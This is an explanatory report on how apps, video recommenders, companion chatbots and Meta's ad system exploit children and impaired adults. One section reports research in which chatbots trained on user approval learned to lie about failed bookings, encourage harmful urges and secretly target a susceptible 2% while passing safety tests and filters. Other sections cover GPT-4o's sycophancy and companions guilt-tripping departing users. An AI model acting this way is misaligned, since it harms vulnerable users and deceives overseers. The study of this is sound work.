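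Some apps make it hard for children to stop playing. After each level, *Race Master* offers only the next one. Another app has no exit button in its games, so the player has to go through the settings page to get back to the start. These designs involve hardly any persuasion. A child who can't read keeps playing because she can't find the way out, and the app records the extra minutes as engagement.

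Some advertisements combined several of these tactics. In 18% of the apps, an advertisement appeared just as the player tried to leave or cancel a purchase. In 22%, advertisements lasted more than 20 seconds and prompted the player to interact before they would close. One prompted the player to swipe, which made Santa shoot people.

Apps used by children whose parents had not finished a four-year college degree had a median of 3.7 manipulative features, compared with 3.0 for other children. Children from poorer households also met more pressure to buy, though the link with income was weak and did not extend to the other kinds of pressure. Price may be part of the explanation, since free apps had a median of three manipulative features and paid apps had one. Apps for general audiences had the most manipulative features. Apps from PBS KIDS, a non-profit children's broadcaster, had none except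 playing the next video automatically, so an app can evidently appeal to preschoolers without these tactics.

The researchers coded the apps without watching the children play them, so the study doesn't measure how much longer anyone played or how much more they bought. They also chose each child's most-used apps, which may have more manipulative features than children's apps in general. Such a difference wouldn't show that the features kept the children playing, because successful developers may have more money to spend on both good games and sales tactics.

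### What companies knew and wanted

In a 2016 paper, Covington, Adams and Sargin of Google described a YouTube recommender that ranked videos by expected watch time. They explained that ranking by clicks had favoured misleading videos, which viewers soon abandoned. Ranking by watch time works well for viewers who notice the trick and leave, but it does much less for a toddler who keeps watching a counterfeit Peppa Pig video.

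Meta's managers also set targets for how much time people spent on its apps. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers showed emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to raise that time by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

The documents about TikTok concern young people more directly. In October 2024, the American broadcaster NPR published passages that Kentucky's lawyers had failed to black out properly in a complaint against the company. According to these passages, TikTok had calculated that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. It had also found that a tool reminding teenagers of a time limit reduced their average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok said that the complaint took outdated documents out of context and selected misleading quotations.

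Many children use these services below the minimum age of 13. In a 2025 survey of 10,092 children aged 11 to 15, cited in a California State Assembly analysis, 63.8% of those under 13 said they used social media. Figueira and colleagues describe two cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that companies knew children were using their services. It said that YouTube, which settled its case in 2019, knew children were watching videos made for them and targeted advertisements at them, while claiming that its service was not for children. In 2024, the FTC alleged that TikTok knew of millions of children on its ordinary service and failed to remove their accounts. TikTok disputed this, saying that many of the allegations were inaccurate or concerned practices it had already changed.

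Thirty-three US states made a similar allegation against Meta in a complaint, a fuller version of which became public in November 2023. They said Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. They also cited internal documents in which staff discussed teenagers' impulsiveness, susceptibility to peer pressure and tendency to underestimate risks, and argued that Meta had designed its products to exploit these traits. Meta replied that the complaint relied on selective quotations and misrepresented its work.

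These documents are the best public evidence of intent, but the companies' opponents in court chose most of the passages. A company may also study teenagers' impulsiveness to protect them. At most, the documents show that some companies tried to get users to spend more time, knew that young users found it hard to stop, and had reports of children below the minimum age. They do not show what the companies' recommenders learned about those children. They also contain little about preschoolers, who are the least able to recognise persuasion.

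### What young users are worth

Platforms don't publish their revenue from minors, so *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in revenue from U.S. youth* (Raffoul, Ward and colleagues, 2023) estimated it from public surveys and market research. By its estimate, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X together earned nearly $11 billion in advertising revenue from American users under 18 in 2022, including about $2.1 billion from children aged 12 and under. Minors accounted for an estimated 41% of Snapchat's American advertising revenue and 35% of TikTok's.

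These revenue estimates rely on surveys of who uses each platform and for how long, and children who lie about their age are difficult to count. The estimates also leave out purchases in games. Even if the true figure were half as large, companies would have a strong financial reason to keep young users watching. But the estimates include revenue from all their viewing, including videos they enjoy and advertisements they recognise, so they don't measure what companies earn by exploiting young users.

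Researchers still dispute how much heavy use harms young people's mental health, but the claim that these products exploit children doesn't depend on the answer. If a cartoon cat shames a four-year-old into pestering her parents until they buy something she would not otherwise have wanted and soon forgets, the family has lost money even if her mental health is no worse.

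## Chatbots trained on users' approval

The cartoon cat in *My Talking Tom 2* repeats lines that a developer wrote in advance, so every child who declines a level meets the same pressure. A chatbot composes a new reply for each person. If its developer keeps retraining it on users' approval, the chatbot could learn which replies win approval from which people. Williams and colleagues tested this possibility, but how much their test tells us about real products depends on the details of its design.

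### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their conversations. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except that in one task GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, gave their ratings. Training then repeated four steps:

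1. The chatbot held a batch of conversations with simulated users.
2. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down", and discarded the rest.
4. They retrained the chatbot to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely, then returned to step 1 with the new version.

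They ran this on four kinds of task.

| Task | What the simulated user brought | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or violence | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking tool always failed to complete | Lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
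| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A politically loaded question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the first runs, every simulated user gave feedback that could reward harm. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The chatbot came across harmful replies through random variation in its own replies, without being given any to imitate and even though its safety training discouraged them. In one conversation after training, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot praised the plan as clever and suggested how to hide it.

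Users are vulnerable for different reasons in different tasks. No customer can see that the booking tool failed, so none can notice the lie. The pharmacist can see what the chatbot is telling her, but she approves because it is what she wanted to hear. Many people in her position would prefer an honest answer, so the researchers stopped assuming that everyone rewards encouragement.

### When 2% of users are susceptible

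In the next runs, Williams and colleagues used only the therapy-style conversations and divided the users into two groups. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with memory keeps from earlier chats. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and everyone else as people who made their own decisions. The researchers set up the feedback so that only the susceptible users rewarded harmful encouragement.

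Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, as in the invented 1,000-user service, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers also created two users who differed only in their susceptibility, and the same trained model encouraged the susceptible user but not the other.

The chatbot could get the highest score only by encouraging the 2% and discouraging the 98%, because treating everyone the same way would have lost it one group's approval. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour came from ordinary personalisation.

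Users' ratings are riskier than paid raters' in this respect because a chatbot with a memory may have a lot of information about the user rating its reply, and could learn to fit its tricks to that user. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

The researchers also took a model from a run in which 10% of users were susceptible and had it write out private reasoning before each reply. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent. But a developer who read it could mistake it for concern for the user.

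### Why the usual safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models with one standard test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answers to 1,070 quiz questions when the user hints at an opinion. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model.

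Behaviour this rare barely changes an average. If a chatbot harms only 2% of users, its overall failure rate can rise by at most two percentage points, even if the test users are just like the real ones. These tests also lacked the cue, since they included no notes about a gullible user.

The researchers then tried adding public safety data to the training. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have concluded that the problem was solved.

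Filtering worked better, though not reliably. GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed any it classified as harmful before they could be used as good examples. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and none worked best in every setting. In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter caught most of the overt harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

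In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. This happened even though the researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. Manipulation that a filter misses can still earn approval and become more common through training.

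A judge model could often identify the overt cases afterwards, provided it saw conversations like those used in training. Usually only the developer has such conversations, so an outside auditor who tests a chatbot with generic questions could miss the problem.

Williams and colleagues repeated the four tasks with three sizes of Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. Problematic behaviour again rose significantly, including in the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters. They tuned these runs less and expect that more tuning would have produced stronger effects. These runs support the general finding about training on approval more than the specific finding about the 2%.

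### How much depends on the simulation

The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness, because the researchers told them what to reward. A booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is a world in which people rate the chatbot more highly after taking up a risky habit. Williams and colleagues accept this but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people give such feedback.

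A second worry is that the notes practically told the chatbot whom to target. The researchers checked this by changing the cue.

| How susceptible users differed from the rest | Result |
|---|---|
| Clearly, in the wording of their message | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes |
| Subtly, in the wording of their message | It struggled to tell users apart in one turn but managed with two |
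| Only in how they responded during the conversation | 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |
| In their favourite colour, red or blue | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes |

The favourite-colour result is the most worrying because it shows that deleting words like "gullible" from a chatbot's memory would not be enough. Anything that correlates with susceptibility could serve as a cue, presumably including a young child's spelling.

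However, these follow-up runs appear to have used equal numbers of susceptible and other users, so they don't show that a chatbot could identify the susceptible 2% of users from a weak cue. If the error rates in the third row applied to 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible, the chatbot would behave harmfully with 15 of those 20 and with 196 of the other 980. Most of those 196 would presumably disapprove, and further training would then probably make the chatbot more cautious. The 2% result is therefore most convincing when the chatbot has good information about each user.

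None of the simulated users were young children. The runs optimised for only one or two turns of conversation; the researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

### What later research adds

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) has since supplied some of the missing evidence from real people. It trained models on a reward meant to stand in for human approval, then asked people to check the answers under time pressure. Training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. People accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

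Ordinary adults also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Their responses are similar to the feedback that Williams and colleagues had to assume, and they came from adults not selected for gullibility.

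El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites the work by Williams and colleagues as part of a growing literature on how feedback can induce manipulation. It also cites newer remedies that reward honesty directly or train models to monitor themselves. Researchers now also study manipulation aimed at vulnerable users as a topic in its own right, as in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

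Nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real users. Doing so would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might learn to harm some of them, which Williams and colleagues considered costly and ethically doubtful. Later work therefore adds little evidence for the claim about targeting a small minority, though it does support the claim that training on approval can reward manipulation.

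### Products tuned for approval and longer chats

Companies have already tuned chatbots on real users' behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system on Chai, a companion app where people chat with invented characters. The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict whether a reply would keep a user talking. The app then generated several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

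In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this raised the average length of conversations by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Chai's users may have enjoyed the new replies more, but as with video feeds, longer sessions alone can't show whether they did. The results also don't show whether some kinds of user stayed longer than others, which we would need to know to detect exploitation.

OpenAI missed the problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy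 in check.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The sycophancy was widespread, and many users noticed it within days. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, the public would probably have taken much longer to notice.

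Some companion apps also pressure users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular apps. In five of them, an average of about 37% of replies used a manipulative tactic. The companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, so they are evidently not necessary for a companion app.

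The researchers then tested these tactics on American adults in controlled chats. After users said goodbye, manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement as neutral ones. The multiple is large partly because people have little reason to answer a polite farewell. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. An operator that counts messages would record an annoyed user's protests as engagement.

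Many adults noticed the pressure, and the more coercive replies made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. This gives companies some reason to avoid the cruder tactics, but less reason when users don't recognise them. The study doesn't show that the apps learned these replies from engagement data. A developer may have written a clingy character, or the model may have imitated the way people say goodbye in fiction.

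Similar behaviour has appeared in toys with built-in chatbots. The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested only a few for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, and found that some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to go. The group didn't measure how children reacted.

### What children make of talking machines

Children may take it seriously when a toy complains about being left alone. For *The Minds of Machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The children generally thought that Alexa could think and have feelings, such as being upset when someone was mean to it, and that it was wrong to hit or shout at either machine.

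For *What Are You Talking To?*, Xu and Warschauer (2020) interviewed 28 children aged three to six and had them draw. Many placed a talking assistant somewhere between a living thing and an object. A child who sees a chatbot this way could correctly answer that it is a machine and still worry about hurting its feelings.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) compared children with adults in *Children conform, adults resist*. Participants judged which of several lines matched another in length after hearing the answers of a group of small robots, which sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The robots had no significant effect on adults, but the accuracy of children aged seven to nine fell from 87% to 75%. When the children were wrong, they gave the same answer as the robots 74% of the time. The robots were physically present and acted as a group, so an app may have less influence. Still,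 any claim that children are especially vulnerable needs this kind of evidence that they are more easily influenced than adults.

Children also tend to overlook the company behind the machine. For *Toys that Listen*, McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017) watched nine pairs of parents and children play with two internet-connected toys. The children often didn't realise that other people could hear what they told the toy. The sample was very small, but the finding points to a gap in the research. Most of these studies examine whether children think a machine has a mind, and few examine whether they understand that a company may gain when they keep talking to it.

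A child has to realise that there is a business behind a chatbot that seems friendly, even though the business never appears in the conversation, and then work out what it wants from her. This probably requires more understanding than recognising a television commercial does. Earlier research on persuasive intent suggests that it would be difficult well beyond the preschool years.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Half distrusted the information AI companions gave. Younger teenagers were modestly more trusting, with 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusting the companions' advice to a large extent, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Teenagers who distrust a chatbot's information may still not notice attempts to keep them talking.

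### Advertising inside a reply

A chatbot can recommend a product in the same voice and paragraph as its ordinary advice. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, adults rarely identified the promoted titles when the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot that put personalised product advertisements in some of its answers. They struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained them.

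If people rate answers with hidden advertising more highly, training on their approval won't remove the advertising. Participants' preference for these answers shows that approval is a poor test of whether someone has noticed a sales pitch. It doesn't prove that the advertisements harmed them, because they probably liked the concrete suggestions, which may have been useful.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of advertising as part of a wider problem. It distinguishes replies that shape what users believe from those that prolong the conversation and those that steer users towards particular choices, though a product recommendation could do all three.

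Operators can keep advertising out of the reply itself. When OpenAI announced a test of advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label advertisements, place them below the answer, and not show them to users who were, or whom it predicted to be, under 18. Labelling and placing advertisements this way restores the visual separation that helps people recognise them on television. The experiments on hidden advertising studied adults, so it is unknown how much worse young children would do, although there is little reason to expect them to do better.

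### Evidence that covert influence can be weak

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) suggests that hidden persuasion does not always work. In the study, 3,160 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

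This result should lower our estimate of how much a general-purpose chatbot can change adults' political opinions through occasional remarks. The open conversation probably worked better because it concentrated on the subject, whereas the covert chatbot could bring it up only when the conversation allowed. Covert persuasion had a large effect in the book experiment, where people had come to choose a book, so it may matter most when people are making a decision.

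The experiment is weaker evidence about susceptible users. Its participants were not children, and the average doesn't rule out larger effects on a few people. Its chatbot was also instructed to persuade everyone, whereas the model in the 2% experiment learned whom to influence. And a companion chatbot can raise its score by keeping a lonely teenager talking for an extra hour, even if it doesn't change any opinion.

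### Rules for minors' chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from user engagement, according to its announcement, *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Weeks before the orders, Reuters had reported the death of a cognitively impaired man whom a Meta chatbot had invited to visit. That November, Character Technologies stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters.

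The FTC appears not to have published findings from its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots. It has since opened an investigation into the safety of AI systems, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies about recent safety incidents. This investigation covers more than companion chatbots, so it isn't necessarily a result of the earlier inquiry.

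California acted sooner, with a companion chatbot law, SB 243, that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

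An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The law therefore limits some of what a chatbot may say to a child but leaves companies free to train it to prolong conversations. The reminders depend on a child choosing to stop after three hours, and a child may know that a chatbot is artificial and still believe that it has feelings.

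In September 2026, California adopted a law requiring chatbot developers to publish yearly assessments of risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). These audits will be of limited use against targeted manipulation if auditors see only average results. Giving auditors access to the kinds of conversation the developer used in training would make the audits more useful.

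New York's law, signed in October 2026, comes closer to covering the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found. It bars companies from offering minors chatbots that build emotional dependency or pretend to be human, with penalties of up to $25,000. It forbids 12 categories of features, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. From 1 January 2027, providers must also check users' ages by more than one method, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID, and then delete the age data.

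Other states have passed various rules. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states by late August. The provisions it tracks include limits on engagement optimisation, which commonly bar chatbots from urging users to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long sessions. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes the tracker, had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

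Congress has considered several proposals but had not passed any of these through both chambers by late August 2026.

| Federal bill | Progress in 2026 | Main provisions on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | The House passed it in June | Disclosure, breaks after three hours of continuous use, mental health safeguards |
| GUARD Act | The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April | A ban on AI companions for minors, and criminal penalties for sexual conduct with minors or soliciting self-harm |
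| CHATBOT Act and Youth AI Privacy Act | Both had passed committee by August | Part of a Senate effort to require privacy safeguards and accounts that parents can manage |

The House approved its package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The main dispute is over a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that senators want to impose one on technology companies, but the House left it out. Such a duty on chatbot companies could cover harm that comes from training, even if lawmakers had not listed the behaviour in advance, but it would also leave companies less sure of what the law requires.

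Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, argues that bans and age verification would cut children off from useful tools without protecting them well. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This is a reasonable objection to a complete ban, but parental controls do little about replies that parents never see. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have pressed states to word these laws in ways that would exempt some of the companies' main products.

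## Adults who cannot recognise persuasion

Dementia or brain injury can take away an adult's ability to recognise persuasion, and some adults with an intellectual disability may never fully develop it. New York's chatbot law protects minors, but a 76-year-old with early dementia uses the same chatbot as any other adult. These adults' situation is otherwise quite different from a child's, but an engagement objective treats their clicks the same way, as evidence of interest.

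### How adults differ from children

Children's understanding of persuasion improves on a rough timetable, which allows a law to set an age limit, but decline in adults is less predictable and can begin before anyone notices. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (2020), Nicholas, Langa and colleagues compared credit records with medical records for 81,364 older Americans living alone. Those who later developed dementia were already missing slightly more bill payments six years before their diagnosis. Missing a bill isn't the same as falling for a sales pitch, but the finding suggests that trouble with money can start long before diagnosis.

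An impaired adult may also manage well one day and badly the next, depending on tiredness, illness or medication. Someone could therefore pass a single test and be confused a week later.

Adults usually control their own money. A five-year-old who wants a $60 doll has to persuade a parent, but an adult who fails to recognise persuasion can pay the advertiser at once. Most adults also have no guardian. A parent can put a child on YouTube Kids, but a wife can't easily do the equivalent for her husband. However, Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan (2026), in *SafeScreen*, propose software that screens videos for people with dementia.

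Adults also have the advantage of a lifetime of experience with advertising. Someone with early dementia may recognise a television commercial immediately and still trust a faked video of a celebrity recommending an investment. Young children often haven't learned what advertisers want, whereas impaired adults may have learned it but be unable to recall or apply it, like the patients with frontal brain damage who kept believing misleading advertisements despite normal intelligence.

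### Age and impairment

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence That Older Adults Are Disproportionately Victimized by Consumer Fraud*. They did not find that older people were more often victims, although many people assume that old age by itself makes people easy to fool. However, surveys of victims have an important gap, because people with dementia rarely take part and may not know that someone has cheated them.

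Experiments do not rely on victims' memories. For *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (2019), Lin, Capecci and colleagues sent simulated scam emails daily for 21 days to 100 young and 58 older internet users without telling them. Overall, 43% clicked on a link in at least one email, and older women were the most susceptible. Young users clicked less as the study went on, but older users did not. This is some evidence of an age difference, though the older group was small and clicking a link is only the first step towards losing money.

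In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues posed as an invented government agency and contacted 644 people whose average age was about 85. Most did not fall for it. About 69% did not engage, 15% engaged but voiced suspicion, and 16% engaged without voicing any. Some of the 69% may have missed the call, and the study had no younger group for comparison.

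Differences among older people may matter more than their age. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex, Real-World Decision Making, and Normal Aging* (2007), Denburg, Cole and colleagues found that healthy older adults who made poor choices in a gambling task were more easily misled by deceptive advertisements than those who chose well.

Evidence that mild cognitive impairment adds to the risk is consistent but modest. In *Mild Cognitive Impairment and Susceptibility to Scams in Old Age*, Han, Boyle and colleagues (2016) gave a five-item questionnaire to 730 older people without dementia, 144 of whom had mild impairment. The impaired group scored 0.125 points higher on susceptibility after adjustment for age, sex and education, which was barely statistically significant. The comparison is fairer than in the dice-game study, whose comparison group was much younger. But the questionnaire asked people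 about their own habits, such as listening to telemarketers, which impaired people may misjudge.

The same questionnaire can give early warning of decline. For *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2019), Boyle, Yu and colleagues followed 935 older people without dementia for about six years, and 151 developed Alzheimer's dementia. Those with lower awareness of scams developed it at a higher rate, with a hazard ratio of 1.56. People's defences against persuasion may therefore weaken while they still appear healthy, which makes a diagnosis a poor test of who needs protection.

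Different kinds of dementia affect this ability differently. Shany-Ur, Poorzand and colleagues (2012), in *Comprehension of insincere communication in neurodegenerative disease*, showed videos of conversations to 102 patients and 77 healthy people. Everyone understood sincere remarks about equally well. Patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which changes personality and social judgement early on, had particular trouble with lies and sarcasm. The other patients' difficulty depended on how impaired they were overall. Actors told these lies, and an advertisement may give fewer clues.

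Direct evidence on intellectual disability and advertising is scarce, so researchers have to infer from related skills. In *Interrogative suggestibility, confabulation, and acquiescence in people with mild learning disabilities*, Clare and Gudjonsson (1993) compared 20 people with mild intellectual disabilities with 20 people of average ability. Those with disabilities gave way to leading questions more often and were more inclined to answer "yes" whatever the question. A salesperson could exploit both tendencies, but the study concerned police interviews and didn't measure how people respond to a feed.

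### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Scam advertisements are an unusually clear case of profiting from people's inability to recognise persuasion, because they earn money only from people who don't recognise them as scams. In November 2025, the news agency Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's investigation of internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The article appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

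In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only if this estimate was at least 95%. An advertiser with a 90% estimate could keep advertising, but had to pay more to win the auctions in which Meta sells advertising space. A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans but leaves users exposed to fraud. If the estimates were accurate, banning advertisers at the 90% level would remove one legitimate business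 for every nine fraudulent ones.

The documents describe other limits on enforcement. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue.

Users who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more scam advertisements, because Meta's software chooses advertisements to match each user's interests. It would treat a click on an advertisement for a false memory-loss cure as a sign of interest in memory-loss cures.

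Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Horwitz that the documents gave a selective and distorted picture. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% was a revenue projection, not a hard limit. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. In tests, charging suspected fraudsters higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total advertising revenue, which counts against the idea that Meta introduced the higher prices simply to make money.

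### How clicks pick out the victims

Neither Meta nor the scammer has to look for confused people, because the software selects for them using clicks. Suppose 100,000 people see a fraudulent investment advertisement. The 1,000 who are susceptible each have a 20% chance of clicking, and everyone else has a 1% chance. The software then shows a similar advertisement only to those who clicked.

| Stage | Susceptible people | Other people | Susceptible share |
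|---|---|---|---|
| See the first advertisement | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Click, and see a second | 200 | 990 | 17% |
| Click again, and see a third | 40 | 10 | 80% |

These numbers are invented, and real software would make people who click more likely to see another scam without excluding everyone else. But they show how two clicks could raise the susceptible share of an audience from 1% to 80%. People who recognise the scam don't click, so they leave the audience, and the remaining audience is more valuable to the scammer.

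Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes Meta's descriptions of its advertising system, which works on a similar principle. Like other recommender systems, it ranks items for each user, but it ranks ads by their predicted value to the advertiser as well as to the user. A newer model learns from a longer history of each user's actions. None of these descriptions mentions vulnerability.

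Meta's tools can also optimise the message. As a test, Horwitz placed advertisements promising a 10% weekly return. Meta's software suggested ten alternatives, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and gave him the option of spending his money on whichever performed best. He declined, but if he had accepted, the software would have favoured the version that drew the most responses. The people who respond to a fraudulent offer are largely those who believe it.

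After Taiwan's government required Meta to verify advertisers' identities, scam advertisements there fell. But Meta found in experiments that its software showed many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries instead, again without anyone at Meta having to choose those users. According to an internal document, both the revenue and the harm had moved.

The documents are stronger evidence for the feedback cycle than for any claim about impaired adults. They indicate that clicking on scams led to more scams, but not how many of the people who clicked had dementia, were curious, or lost money. To find out, researchers would need to link Meta's records of what people clicked to medical and financial records.

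### Lawsuits and regulators

Some of Meta's opponents allege more than the documents show. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and USVI DOJ's *DLCA v Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta's algorithms direct fraudulent advertisements to the people most vulnerable to each scam. Wagner's *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited from scam* (2026) reports that the county made a similar allegation in May 2026 and said the scams particularly targeted older people and families. The county's argument about targeting relies mainly on Reuters' reporting and on Meta's public descriptions of its software, so it adds little independent evidence.

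In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). One ad the state cited promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The obvious audience for this ad is people worried about their memory, some of whom will already have trouble judging the claim.

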